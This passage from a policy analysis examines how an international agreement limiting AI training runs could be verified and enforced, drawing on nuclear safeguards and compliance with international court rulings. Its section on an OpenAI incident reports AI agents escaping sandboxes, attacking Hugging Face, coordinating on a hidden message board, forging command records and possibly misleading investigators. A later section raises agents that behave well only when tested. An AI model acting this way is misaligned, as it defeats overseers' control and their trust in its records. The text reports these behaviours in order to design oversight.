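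Her ranking measures how easily someone could start each of the three, not how much each would reveal. The IAEA's database is useful because analysts can compare it with states' declarations and inspectors' observations, and AI does not yet have either. The hardware list is the hardest of the three to obtain, but A would learn the most about B from it.

It would also work better for chips than for nuclear material. Inspectors balance a facility's books with

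$$\text{missing} = \text{opening stock} + \text{arrivals} - \text{departures} - \text{closing stock}.$$

If a large plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, inspectors can't be sure about 80 kilograms, which the IAEA considers enough for ten bombs. Chips, by contrast, can be counted exactly. If a data centre starts with 30,000, receives 5,000, scraps 1,000 and ends with 33,800, then 200 are missing, and inspectors can identify them by their serial numbers.

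The workload also looks manageable. Grossi told the Security Council that in a year his inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, or about ten days at each. Koopmanschap and Barten's highest estimate of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts was 1,325. But if the limit were strict enough to require inspecting the 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts, the same staff would have only half a day to a day and a half at each.

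The equation fails for the model itself. Stealing plutonium reduces the closing stock, but copying a model's parameters, also called its weights, leaves the original in place, so the equation gives zero. Inspectors could seal every drive in the building and still not know whether someone had already taken a copy.

The dating method that inspectors used to catch North Korea has no natural equivalent for computer records either, because they don't age and anyone who controls the machine can change their dates. Inspectors can get around this only if the data centre sends them digital fingerprints of its records while the work is going on.

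Measuring what a model can do is harder still. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that an inspector who counts centrifuges needn't be as capable as the people who built them, whereas someone who tests an AI system's abilities may have to be. This is a good argument against relying on capability tests alone, but it doesn't apply to counting chips.

These differences make an interruption in inspections far more damaging to AI verification. If Iran readmits inspectors, they can look for the 440.9 kilograms and weigh whatever they find. If B shut inspectors out for the same 17 months, they could count its chips when they returned, but 10,000 H100s would have had time to complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations with seven months to spare. The inspectors couldn't learn how many copies of the model existed by recounting the chips. This is a strong reason to keep the MIRI draft's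 rule that operators must switch off declared chips whose work inspectors can't verify.

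## Judging by precedent: whether states follow international rulings

Suppose the panel orders B to seal the model from its hall and leave 100,000 chips idle for a year. No court has ever given such an order, so the evidence on whether B would obey comes from rulings about borders, fishing grounds, tariffs, human rights and wars. Few of these rulings required a state to give up something it thought might decide a contest with its main rival.

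Compliance means that the loser does what the ruling requires, but this can be hard to observe. In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ordered Albania to compensate Britain for warships that had struck mines in the Corfu Channel. Albania refused to pay, Britain held on to Albanian gold that the Allies had recovered from the Nazis, and the two governments settled only in 1992, after a change of regime in Albania. A researcher could count this as defiance, as compliance 43 years late, or as a deal that had little to do with the court. Paulson (2004), who studied compliance with the court's judgments, cites a warning from the court's registrar that a government's declarations may not match its conduct. He also quotes a judge's complaint that the court's business appears "in lavish detail" up to the judgment, but that it is hard to find out what happened next. Compliance with rulings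 under an AI agreement would be easier to observe, because the agreement's inspectors could keep checking after the ruling.

Missing records make old compliance rates especially doubtful. *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (Posner and Yoo, 2005) counts 467 international arbitrations between 1794 and 1989. Its source reports whether the loser complied in only 220 of them, and the loser did so in 206, or 94%. If the loser defied the ruling in all the other cases, the rate falls to 44%. Open defiance tends to leave letters of protest behind, so the true rate is probably closer to 94%, but nobody has checked.

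Even an accurate compliance rate can mislead. In the 1990s a group of scholars observed that states mostly kept their treaties without the threat of punishment. They concluded that breaches usually came from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that help and discussion would work better than penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story about a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and 15 in a district that hasn't. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, although her own orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

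States also choose what they commit to, so Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two states with tariffs of 100%, suspending the agreement for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Even permanent suspension can't support a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. The exact numbers depend on assumed payoffs, but the same problem would arise with AI. If A and B capped training runs at a size neither had planned to reach, both would comply perfectly and the agreement would change nothing. The MIRI draft's limit of $10^{24}$ operations is very deep by comparison, so high compliance with shallow treaties is little evidence of how well states would keep it.

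### How disputes reach the court

States choose which disputes to take to court as well as which treaties to join. They can submit a particular dispute to the ICJ by special agreement, accept its jurisdiction in a treaty clause, or accept it in advance for legal disputes generally. Posner and Yoo compared the three routes using judgments from 1947 to 2003 that Ginsburg and McAdams (2004) had coded in *Adjudicating in anarchy*.

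| How the court got the case | Loser complied | Loser did not | Not coded | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special agreement | 12 | 2 | 1 | 86% |
| Treaty clause | 9 | 6 | 32 | 60% |
| General acceptance in advance | 4 | 6 | 20 | 40% |

Posner and Yoo give an overall compliance rate of 61.9%, which is the average of the three percentages. Pooling the cases gives 25 out of 39, or 64%. If the route made no difference, a gap as large as the one between special agreement and general acceptance would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But the samples are so small that reclassifying two of the six defiant states in the bottom row as compliant would raise the rate there to 60%, and the gap could then easily be due to chance.

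The gap could also be real without meaning that special agreements make states more obedient. Let $v$ be what a state loses by obeying a ruling and $k$ what it loses by defying it, so that it obeys when $v<k$. Assume that $v$ varies evenly from 0 to 100 across disputes, and that $k$ is always 40. A court that hears every dispute gets 40% compliance. If states submit only the disputes in which $v$ is below 47, the rate becomes

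$$\frac{40}{47}\approx 85\%.$$

I chose these figures to match the table, but they show that a court with a high compliance rate may be no more powerful than one with a low rate.

Studies of the court's more recent cases find better compliance. Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, cite Paulson's count of 14 cases filed since 1987. The losing states complied fully in nine cases and partly in five. Of the five states that had signed special agreements, three complied only in part. Constanze Schulte's 2004 book also found that open defiance of final judgments was rare. Llamzon (2008), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, reviewed decisions since the mid-1980s and judged that states had complied substantially, if imperfectly, with nearly all of them.

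These studies differ from the table partly because they give credit for partial compliance. The states subject to the court had also changed, and a court's record tends to improve when the states most likely to defy it have left. France withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in 1974 and the United States did so in 1985, each in connection with a case against it.

Temporary orders have a much worse record than final judgments. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) reports that compliance with the ICJ's judgments remains strong, but that Myanmar, Russia and Israel have largely ignored its temporary orders to prevent genocide or halt military operations. The court issued ten such orders in its first 50 years and eight in the year to July 2024. The UN Security Council can enforce the court's judgments but has never done so.

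States have less chance to filter these disputes, because a request for a temporary order often comes in the middle of a war, when they would have to give up the most to obey. The on-call judge who could order B to stop its chips for seven days could face a similar problem. B would give up far less by obeying such an order than by calling off an invasion, so it might well obey if it had months of training left, but it would be much less likely to if a decisive model were only hours from completion. Chip-import licences should therefore lapse automatically after a refusal to obey, as well as after a finding of violation.

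Garay and colleagues want other states to help with enforcement. They argue that a state bound by a ruling owes compliance to every other state, as well as to its opponent. Any state could then respond to defiance with countermeasures. These are steps that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty duty, but that a state may take to make another stop breaking the law. They acknowledge the objections that this could cause chaos and favour powerful states. Negotiators of an AI agreement wouldn't have to settle the legal theory if they wrote into the text that every member may stop selling chips to a state that defies a ruling.

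### Land, rivers and the sea

Studies that sample disputes rather than judgments have less selection bias because they include disputes that never reached a court. In *International Institutions and Compliance with Agreements*, Mitchell and Hensel (2007) examined competing claims to territory, sea areas and cross-border rivers, where one side's gain is usually the other's loss. They found that states were more likely to keep an agreement if an international institution had actively helped to reach it. Gent and Shannon (2010) studied the same three kinds of claim and found that arbitration and court rulings ended them more often than direct talks or non-binding mediation did.

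Some selection bias remains, because governments seldom accept binding settlement and may do so mainly when they are already close to a deal. But Allee and Huth found in 2006 that judges don't always get the easy disputes. They analysed nearly 1,500 rounds of talks about disputed territory between 1919 and 1995. Leaders who expected a heavy political backlash at home for conceding land in negotiations were more likely to choose a court or arbitrator, whose ruling they could blame for any loss.

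A ruling can also work without any sanction, by helping each side predict what the other will do. Ginsburg and McAdams build their theory on this idea. Suppose A and B both claim a strip of land. If both insist, they fight and each gets −4. If one insists and the other yields, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. Before a ruling, they may each insist in the hope that the other will back down. Once a court awards the strip to A, B expects A to insist, so B yields because 1 is better than −4.

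This doesn't work if B does better by defying the ruling whatever A does, as B would if a secret model gave it a decisive lead. It could work well when both sides want to keep the agreement but honestly disagree about what it means. If A and B don't know whether continuing an old run counts as cheating, A may retaliate against something B thought was legal. A ruling on the meaning of "a training run" would give them the same answer, and both may care more about having a shared answer than about which answer it is.

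Libya's withdrawal from the Aouzou Strip is the textbook case of a state obeying an international ruling. Libya had occupied this stretch of desert since 1973 and fought Chad over it several times before the two countries agreed to take the dispute to the ICJ. In February 1994 the court awarded the strip to Chad by 16 votes to one. The two governments signed a withdrawal plan in April, and nine UN military observers watched the last Libyan troops leave by the end of May.

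Libya had reasons to obey besides the ruling itself. Chad had badly beaten its army in 1987, Libya was under UN sanctions over the Lockerbie bombing, and the strip had little proven economic value. The withdrawal was also easy to verify, because observers could see that soldiers had left a desert base. Confirming that B has deleted every copy of a model is much harder.

States do not always comply with a ruling, even when they have agreed to accept it and observers are present. Ethiopia and Eritrea ended a war in 2000 by promising to accept a boundary commission's decision as final. In 2002 the commission awarded Badme, the village where the war had begun, to Eritrea. Ethiopia refused to hand it over, even though UN peacekeepers were patrolling the border. It did not announce that it would fully accept the decision until 2018. Badme had almost no economic value, but tens of thousands of people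 had died in the war, and Ethiopia's leaders had told the public that they had won it.

### Whether the parties should control the judges

Posner and Yoo controversially argue from the court's record that there is no evidence that independence makes tribunals more effective. Their stronger thesis is that independence makes them less effective. They call a tribunal dependent if the disputing states appoint its members for a single case, and independent if its members serve fixed terms and can hear a case without fresh consent from the accused state. They argue that arbitrators who want to work again have a reason to produce rulings that both states can accept. Independent judges may follow moral ideals or the interests of other states, and governments may respond by ignoring their rulings.

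Each tribunal can score up to five points for independence, one each for compulsory jurisdiction, no requirement that the judges include nationals of the parties, a permanent body, fixed terms, and a right for other states to intervene. The figures include the panels of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the system that the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced in 1995.

| Tribunal | Independence | Full compliance |
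|---|---|---|
| One-off arbitration | 0 | 44–94% |
| GATT panels | 0 | 38% |
| ICJ, by treaty clause or special agreement | 2 | 72% |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | 3 | 4% |
| ICJ, by general acceptance | 4 | 40% |
| European Court of Justice | 4 | 82% |
| European Court of Human Rights | 4 | 80% |
| WTO | 5 | 66% |

The table supports the weaker thesis but not the stronger one. The correlation between its two columns is between −0.04 and 0.34, depending on the figure used for arbitration. Posner and Yoo set the two European courts aside because they think Europe has a political community that the rest of the world lacks. Without those courts, the correlation is between −0.27 and 0.12. With only six or eight tribunals, none of these values differs meaningfully from zero. The columns also mix measures, since the two trade figures count complaints that ended in full concessions, including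 settlements.

Helfer and Slaughter object to setting Europe aside, because the European Court of Human Rights then covered 45 states, including Russia, Turkey and Azerbaijan. They also think that whether private people can bring cases matters more than independence, and that Posner and Yoo left this out. When private people can sue, national courts, lawyers and campaigners put pressure on their own government to obey. A low compliance rate can also conceal a large effect, because states under a demanding treaty may fall short of its court's rulings and still behave much better than they would have without them.

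Helfer and Slaughter's theory of "constrained independence" is that governments create independent courts to make their promises believable, then limit the judges more subtly, for example through appointments and the wording of the treaty. They point out that states keep founding independent tribunals and using them more. By one count they cite, over 80% of the cases international tribunals heard up to 2002 were heard in the last 13 years of that period. However, much of this activity was in Europe, and it shows what governments found useful, not necessarily what made them obey rulings.

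Neither side's best evidence fits A and B very well. Helfer and Slaughter's depends largely on individuals who can sue governments, and few people in B would know about a secret training run, let alone dare to sue over it. Posner and Yoo's depends on states agreeing to a hearing after a dispute has begun, and B wouldn't agree if it were guilty. A tribunal with a higher compliance rate may also resolve fewer disputes because it hears fewer. Suppose A and B have 100 disputes. If they agree to submit 20, a compliance rate of 86% resolves about 17. If A can submit 60 without B's consent, a rate of 40% resolves 24.

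Dependent judges may also want to give each side something. They can do that when drawing a border, but not easily when deciding whether B's second run continued its first.

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal is Posner and Yoo's most impressive example. The two governments set it up in 1981, after the hostage crisis, with three judges from each country and three from elsewhere. It has resolved nearly all of its about 3,900 claims and awarded more than $2 billion to Americans and about $1 billion to Iranians. But the United States had first moved part of Iran's frozen assets into an account at a foreign bank, and awards against Iran were paid from that account. Iran couldn't keep the money by defying a ruling, so the account may explain the tribunal's success better than the way the parties chose its judges.

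### Disputes that end before a judgment

A court can affect disputes it never decides. Suppose state A has an 80% chance of winning a case against state B, and B would lose 10 if A won. B should then accept any settlement in which it loses less than 8. But if B could ignore the judgment and lose only 2, it should offer no more than 1.6. Early settlement therefore depends on what would happen after a judgment.

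Trade disputes provide the best data on whether states follow international rulings. Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt studied how complaints ended and found that defendants made most of their concessions before a panel had ruled. Posner and Yoo take figures from this work for 380 complaints between 1980 and 2000. Defendants made full concessions in 38% of cases under the GATT and 66% under the WTO. Compliance after an unfavourable ruling rose less, from 54% of 68 cases under the GATT to 73% of 41 under the WTO, and this increase could be due to chance.

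The WTO's stricter procedure may not explain the extra concessions. Posner and Yoo point out that the WTO also introduced new rules on services and intellectual property, which may have brought in easy cases. In disputes between the United States and the European Union, the improvement was no longer statistically significant once researchers controlled for those subjects. The data also leave out disputes settled before a complaint was filed, and a court that frightened states into obeying the rules would lead to many such settlements.

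The winner's ability to retaliate against the loser seems to matter more than the procedure. The economist Chad Bown measured whether defendants' imports from complainants grew after disputes from 1973 to 1998. He found no evidence that the WTO did better than the GATT. Complaints did more to open markets when the complainant bought a large share of the defendant's exports and so could retaliate. In November 2003 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against American steel tariffs, and the European Union prepared to tax about $2 billion of American goods. President Bush lifted the tariffs 24 days after the ruling.

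Rulings can also change the behaviour of states that weren't parties to the case. In 2014 Helfer and Voeten found that when the European Court of Human Rights ruled against one country on the rights of gay and transgender people, other countries became more likely to change their own laws. The effect was greatest where the public was hostile but national courts could apply the judgment, or where the government wasn't opposed to the change. An AI panel that ruled on what counts as a training run would similarly tell every other member how to count its runs. Such a ruling is unlikely to have the same effect on a secret military project, because no national court would know about it.

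*International Institutions Mobilize* (2013), a political scientist's post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, argues that international institutions change a government's behaviour when the people at home who want it to comply are strong enough to win with outside help but too weak to win without it. In B these people might be the owners of commercial data centres, who need imported chips and would lose them in a dispute over a military run. They could influence a government that was divided about the run, but probably not one whose leaders all wanted it.

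### When great powers lose

The United States and China have both rejected rulings on their security and obeyed rulings on trade.

In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ for mining its harbours and supporting the Contra rebels. Three days earlier the United States had declared that its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes arising in Central America. The judges rejected this because the United States had promised six months' notice of any change. The United States then stopped taking part in the case and withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In 1986 the court found that the United States had broken international law. The United States ignored the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after voters had replaced the government that brought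 the case. The judgment embarrassed the US government and gave its domestic critics an argument, but Congress had its own reasons for limiting aid to the Contras, so it is hard to give the court much credit for those limits.

China behaved similarly over the South China Sea. In 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allows one party to start certain cases without the other's consent. China refused to take part. In July 2016 the arbitrators found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources in most of the sea, and ruled that Mischief Reef, where China had built an artificial island, lay in the Philippines' economic zone. China called the award void and kept the island. A few months later it let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, another disputed site, but a new Philippine president was then seeking better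 relations with Beijing, and Chinese ships have obstructed the fishermen since. The award had a clearer effect on other governments, several of which have cited it in rejecting China's claims.

| Ruling against | What obeying required | Main pressure on the loser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 1994 | Leaving a desert strip | Earlier defeat and isolation | Obeyed within four months |
| United States, 1986 | Ending support for rebels and paying compensation | Criticism | Ignored |
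| United States, 2003 | Lifting steel tariffs | European retaliation | Obeyed within a month |
| China, 2014 | Ending export limits on rare earths | Possible retaliation | Ended the limits in 2015 |
| China, 2016 | Giving up rights claimed in a strategic sea | Criticism | Rejected |

Five chosen cases prove little, but they fit a simple model in which a state obeys a ruling when obeying would harm it less than defying it. They also suggest that governments don't have a fixed attitude to international rulings. A ruling on a secret AI programme would be much more like the ones that the United States and China ignored.

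Sometimes a government wants to comply with a ruling but can't. The United States had promised to tell arrested foreigners they could contact their consulates, but local police often failed to do so. The ICJ ordered the United States to delay the executions of a Paraguayan in 1998 and a German in 1999, but Virginia and Arizona executed them anyway. In 2004 the court told the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexicans. President Bush instructed state courts to do so, but in 2008 the Supreme Court held that neither the judgment nor his instruction bound those courts without a law from Congress, and Texas executed one of the men. An AI agreement should therefore require each member, before the agreement takes effect, to pass a law making rulings binding on its companies and officials.

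A state that loses a case may also withdraw from the treaty that let it be sued, or campaign against the court. In 2005 the United States withdrew from the treaty clause that had allowed the consular cases. In November 2012 the ICJ gave Nicaragua a large area of sea that Colombia claimed, and eight days later Colombia announced its withdrawal from the regional treaty that had let Nicaragua sue. The withdrawal took a year to take effect, and Nicaragua filed two more cases in that time. In southern Africa, a regional tribunal ruled in 2008 that Zimbabwe had unlawfully seized white farmers' land. Zimbabwe campaigned against the tribunal, and in 2010 the region's leaders suspended it.

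Both the United States and Colombia could leave the court's jurisdiction without leaving the wider arrangements they valued. If the AI agreement lets B drop the dispute clause separately, B may do so after its first serious defeat. If B must leave the whole agreement to escape the clause, a single ruling could drive it out and end the limits on training. Tying the clause to the whole agreement is still better for disputes about facts and definitions, because B would have to give up all the agreement's benefits to avoid a fairly small loss. Doing so would be riskier if the clause let a judge shut down B's most important project.

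### Would B obey?

Let $c$ be what B loses by obeying the ruling, $r$ what A and other states would take from it if it refused, and $g$ what it would lose if its refusal destroyed the agreement. B has reason to obey when

$$c < r+g.$$

Suppose B continued an old run because it honestly thought this was legal, and the model is useful but ordinary. If $c=2$, $r=3$ and $g=6$, B should obey the ruling. Its leaders might even welcome it, because they could blame the panel when their own engineers complained. But if the model gives B a decisive lead, $c$ might be 50, and a penalty of 3 won't persuade B to give the model up.

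The value of the agreement matters in both cases. If algorithms have improved so much that the limit no longer restrains A, $g$ may fall to zero. If A also has little left to retaliate with, so that $r=1$, B will ignore even the ruling on its honest mistake, because a tribunal can't preserve an agreement that the parties no longer want.

The designer can make rulings easier to obey by having the panel rule earlier. B could ask whether a continued run counts as a new one before starting it, when accepting the answer would mean giving up only a plan. Once B has used five months and a great deal of electricity on the model, it will be much more reluctant to accept a ruling against it. The agreement should require the panel to answer within a few days and protect any state that relies on the answer, or developers won't bother to ask.

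Whether states comply also depends on the remedy. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has usually ordered governments both to compensate victims and to punish the officials responsible or change the law. Posner and Yoo found that governments paid in full in about 24% of cases but routinely ignored the other orders. For B, leaving chips idle would be roughly like paying compensation, and handing over the people who ran a secret programme would be like punishing its own officials.

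A and B could also copy the Iranian account. Each could deposit $2 billion with a bank in a third country, which would pay out on the panel's order. That is about three times what the 20,000 chips in B's hall cost, so it would cover many ordinary violations without B's cooperation. B would have to refill the account after each payment. It could refuse, but A would learn of the refusal the same day, long before it could expect to find another hidden hall.

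## Comparing the body with its alternatives

A tribunal and an inspectorate can be worth having even if B might ignore the tribunal and the inspectors might miss B's hall, as long as A and B would do worse without them. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the nirvana approach, which rejects a real institution because it falls short of an ideal one. No government can choose perfect compliance, so A has to compare having an inspectorate with what it would do about B's hall without one.

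Most of the alternatives would continue alongside an inspectorate, so the inspectorate should be judged by how much it adds. Suppose satellites and spies find 30% of hidden runs, and inspectors alone would find 50%. If their chances of finding a run are independent, together they find 65%, so the inspectors add 35 percentage points. They add less if they mostly visit places the satellites have already found.

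The answer also depends on what A would do without inspectors. If A would still sign a limit on training and monitor B by satellite, the inspectorate only has to improve on satellite monitoring. If A would refuse to sign, the alternative is an unrestricted race, which is much easier to improve on.

The table gives rough judgments, as of December 2026, of how well seven alternatives could check a limit on training runs.

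| Alternative | Impartiality | Reliability | Speed | Secrecy | Cost | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies alone | None; each state judges its rival | Good for large buildings, poor for the computing inside | Days for a building, perhaps never for a run | Host admits nobody; watcher hides its sources | High, but already paid | In use |
| Bilateral commission | Balanced, but no neutral member | Depends on what each side brings | Weeks to years | High | Very low | Good |
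| Hotlines and other confidence-building measures | Balanced | Low; a state chooses what to share | Minutes to days | High | Very low | Partly agreed |
| Network of national institutes | Depends on the developers' government | Good on models it receives, none on hidden runs | Weeks | Moderate | Moderate | Exists among allies |
| Private auditors and embedded evaluators | Depends on the company's consent | Good where admitted | Weeks, or hours if embedded | Company can withhold secrets | Low | Voluntary |
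| Threatened sabotage | None | Depends on spies | Hours or days | High | Low unless someone carries it out | Needs no agreement |
| Treaty-following AI agents | Equal in principle | Unproven | Immediate | High until someone has to check the agents | Unknown | Not ready |

### What rivals can do without a third party

When state A monitors state B with its own satellites, A trusts the images because it controls the satellites, and other states distrust them for the same reason. A will also use the satellites to look for B's violations, not its own. When the evidence is inconclusive, A has to act on suspicion or do nothing. The United States acted on suspicion when it bombed a factory in Sudan in 1998, relying on satellite images as well as a soil sample, according to Lewis. Sudan asked the UN to send investigators afterwards, but none went. Inspectors could have checked the factory before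 the attack if the United States had been willing to wait.

A bilateral commission would let A raise its suspicion with B in private. The United States and the Soviet Union created one in 1972 for their missile treaties. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't allow it. Moscow claimed the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and the commission couldn't settle the matter because both sides had to agree to any conclusion. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The six-year delay did little harm because the radar never came into service, but a similar delay would matter more to A, since B's hall could finish a run of $10^{26}$ operations in five months.

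Hotlines work much faster. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes the US-China incident channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other without verifying anything. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 2016 President Obama used it to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Such measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

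A hotline would be better than an inspectorate if an AI agent from B attacked A's hospitals and A had an hour to decide whether B's government had ordered the attack. A hotline would be almost useless for a secret training run, because B would deny the run. Regular notices of training runs could still help a little. As War on the Rocks points out, a departure from expected behaviour can serve as an early warning. If B stopped sending notices, A would know to look harder.

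A could also threaten to sabotage any project that might give B a decisive lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the great powers are already in this position, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. A state would start with spying and covert cyberattacks and could go as far as bombing data centres. A rival that fears losing its whole investment may hold back.

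But A can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about, and sabotage may only cause a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. B also has no reason to stop unless it believes that A will then leave it alone. An inspectorate could help by certifying that B's chips are idle. Without one, A might attack a data hall used for weather forecasting, and B might retaliate.

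### Washington and the British institute

National institutes already test advanced models, so a network of them looks like the easiest substitute for an international inspectorate. Britain's AI Security Institute says that it and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. In May 2026 the British institute also agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. But most leading models come from American companies, and Washington's actions in 2026 showed that the network depends heavily on the American government.

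In May, leading American companies agreed to let the US institute review their models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that officials were not blocking releases. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States and cited a security concern that the department did not at first disclose, according to the US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global governance.

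On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute. No major model had bypassed the institute before, and comparable American organisations did get access, according to a Financial Times report cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request. A senior American official defended it by saying "they're American companies", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

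LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also attributes the Mythos 5.1 decision to the request. That is uncertain, because other reports place the decision before the request and Anthropic hasn't explained it. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it never lost all access.

In October, Washington conceded after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied it. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

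Britain is a close American ally with the best-funded institute of its kind, yet Washington could still interrupt its access to models by asking two companies. A rival's institute could hardly expect better. A treaty right of access wouldn't prevent a refusal either, but it would make refusal a breach that other members could respond to. Britain could only lobby, although this worked within weeks, much faster than any court would have. Whatever access they have, institutes can test only the models they receive, so they would never find B's hidden hall.

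### Six days inside OpenAI

Private evaluators need the consent of the company they investigate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

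OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from a hidden message board the agents used. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the AI analysis they needed, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

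OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, except for the investigation's general scope and terms. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model behind about 95% of the agents. They had to leave out OpenAI's safeguards and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, thinks that break-in was probably more important than the attack they studied, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

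The investigators still learned that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. To test whether their records were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

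The investigators had two difficulties that an international inspectorate would also face. First, the agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and at least 96 transcripts contained these false records. An inspector may therefore find forged logs even when the government and the company are both honest. Second, the investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. Hjalmar Wijk of METR called the analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, and the team couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

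The report appeared 44 days after the period it covered. Ajeya Cotra of METR told The Indian Express that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. The team would have published a much poorer account if OpenAI hadn't invited them back. An inspectorate with a right to return could decide for itself when it had seen enough.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company all the time, could notice problems sooner and wouldn't have to learn its systems in a week. They would still depend on the company unless the law protected their access. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. A national law could provide both within A, but it can't give investigators access to laboratories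 in B, and B's defence ministry is unlikely to invite METR to investigate.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building compliance into the AI agents that governments use. Such an agent would follow its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, it would look for clauses the action might break, consider plausible readings of them and, where the text was unclear, consult the rulings of any tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the probability of a breach and refuse if that exceeded what the treaty allowed.

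Suppose B tells one of these agents to schedule the second run in its hall. The agent has to decide whether continuing an earlier run counts as a new one, the same question A and B can't settle. It could follow a tribunal's ruling if there were one, so the proposal works better with an adjudicating body. The permitted risk also accumulates across tasks. If the agent accepts any task with less than a 5% chance of a breach, and B gives it 1,000 tasks that each carry a 4% chance, it will commit about 40 breaches on average.

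The agent would have to reason about law competently and honestly, and the evidence that it could is mixed. AI-written submissions entered anonymously in a leading international law competition in 2025 received average to superior scores, but judges found their substantive analysis weak. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary law but then didn't use that method. An agent trained to please its user may choose whichever reading suits B, or behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. *Treaty-Following AI* accepts that current agents are probably too brittle for this role.

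International law doesn't clearly attribute an autonomous agent's acts to the state that deployed it, so it is unclear who answers for a breach. The paper's preferred solution is to read the existing rules on state responsibility so that a state answers for its agents much as it does for its officials, even when they exceed their instructions. The paper rejects making agents legal persons under international law, because the state could then blame the agent. Negotiators could also list the models that the treaty covers, so that an agent couldn't reason that the treaty didn't apply to it.

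A must still be able to check that B uses the approved agents and hasn't altered them. Checking this inside B's intelligence service would require much of the access the proposal is meant to avoid. B could also give the forbidden work to people or to an ordinary agent. The idea is more promising for duties whose results the other side can see, such as a regular transfer of money or technology. It may also become more necessary, because human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them, and a government that replaces them with obedient agents removes some of the whistleblowers that inspectors rely on.

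### When satellites alone are the better choice

Suppose A must either watch B with satellites and spies alone or add an inspectorate that can also enter A's own data centres. Each year there is a 10% chance that B makes a forbidden run. A loses 100 units if it misses one and 20 if it acts on a false alarm. Satellites and spies detect 30% of forbidden runs and raise a false alarm in 10% of years when B is honest. Inspectors raise detection to 60% and halve the false alarms by checking suspicions on site. With inspectors, A also spends 0.5 units a year on running them and loses 2 units in secrets.

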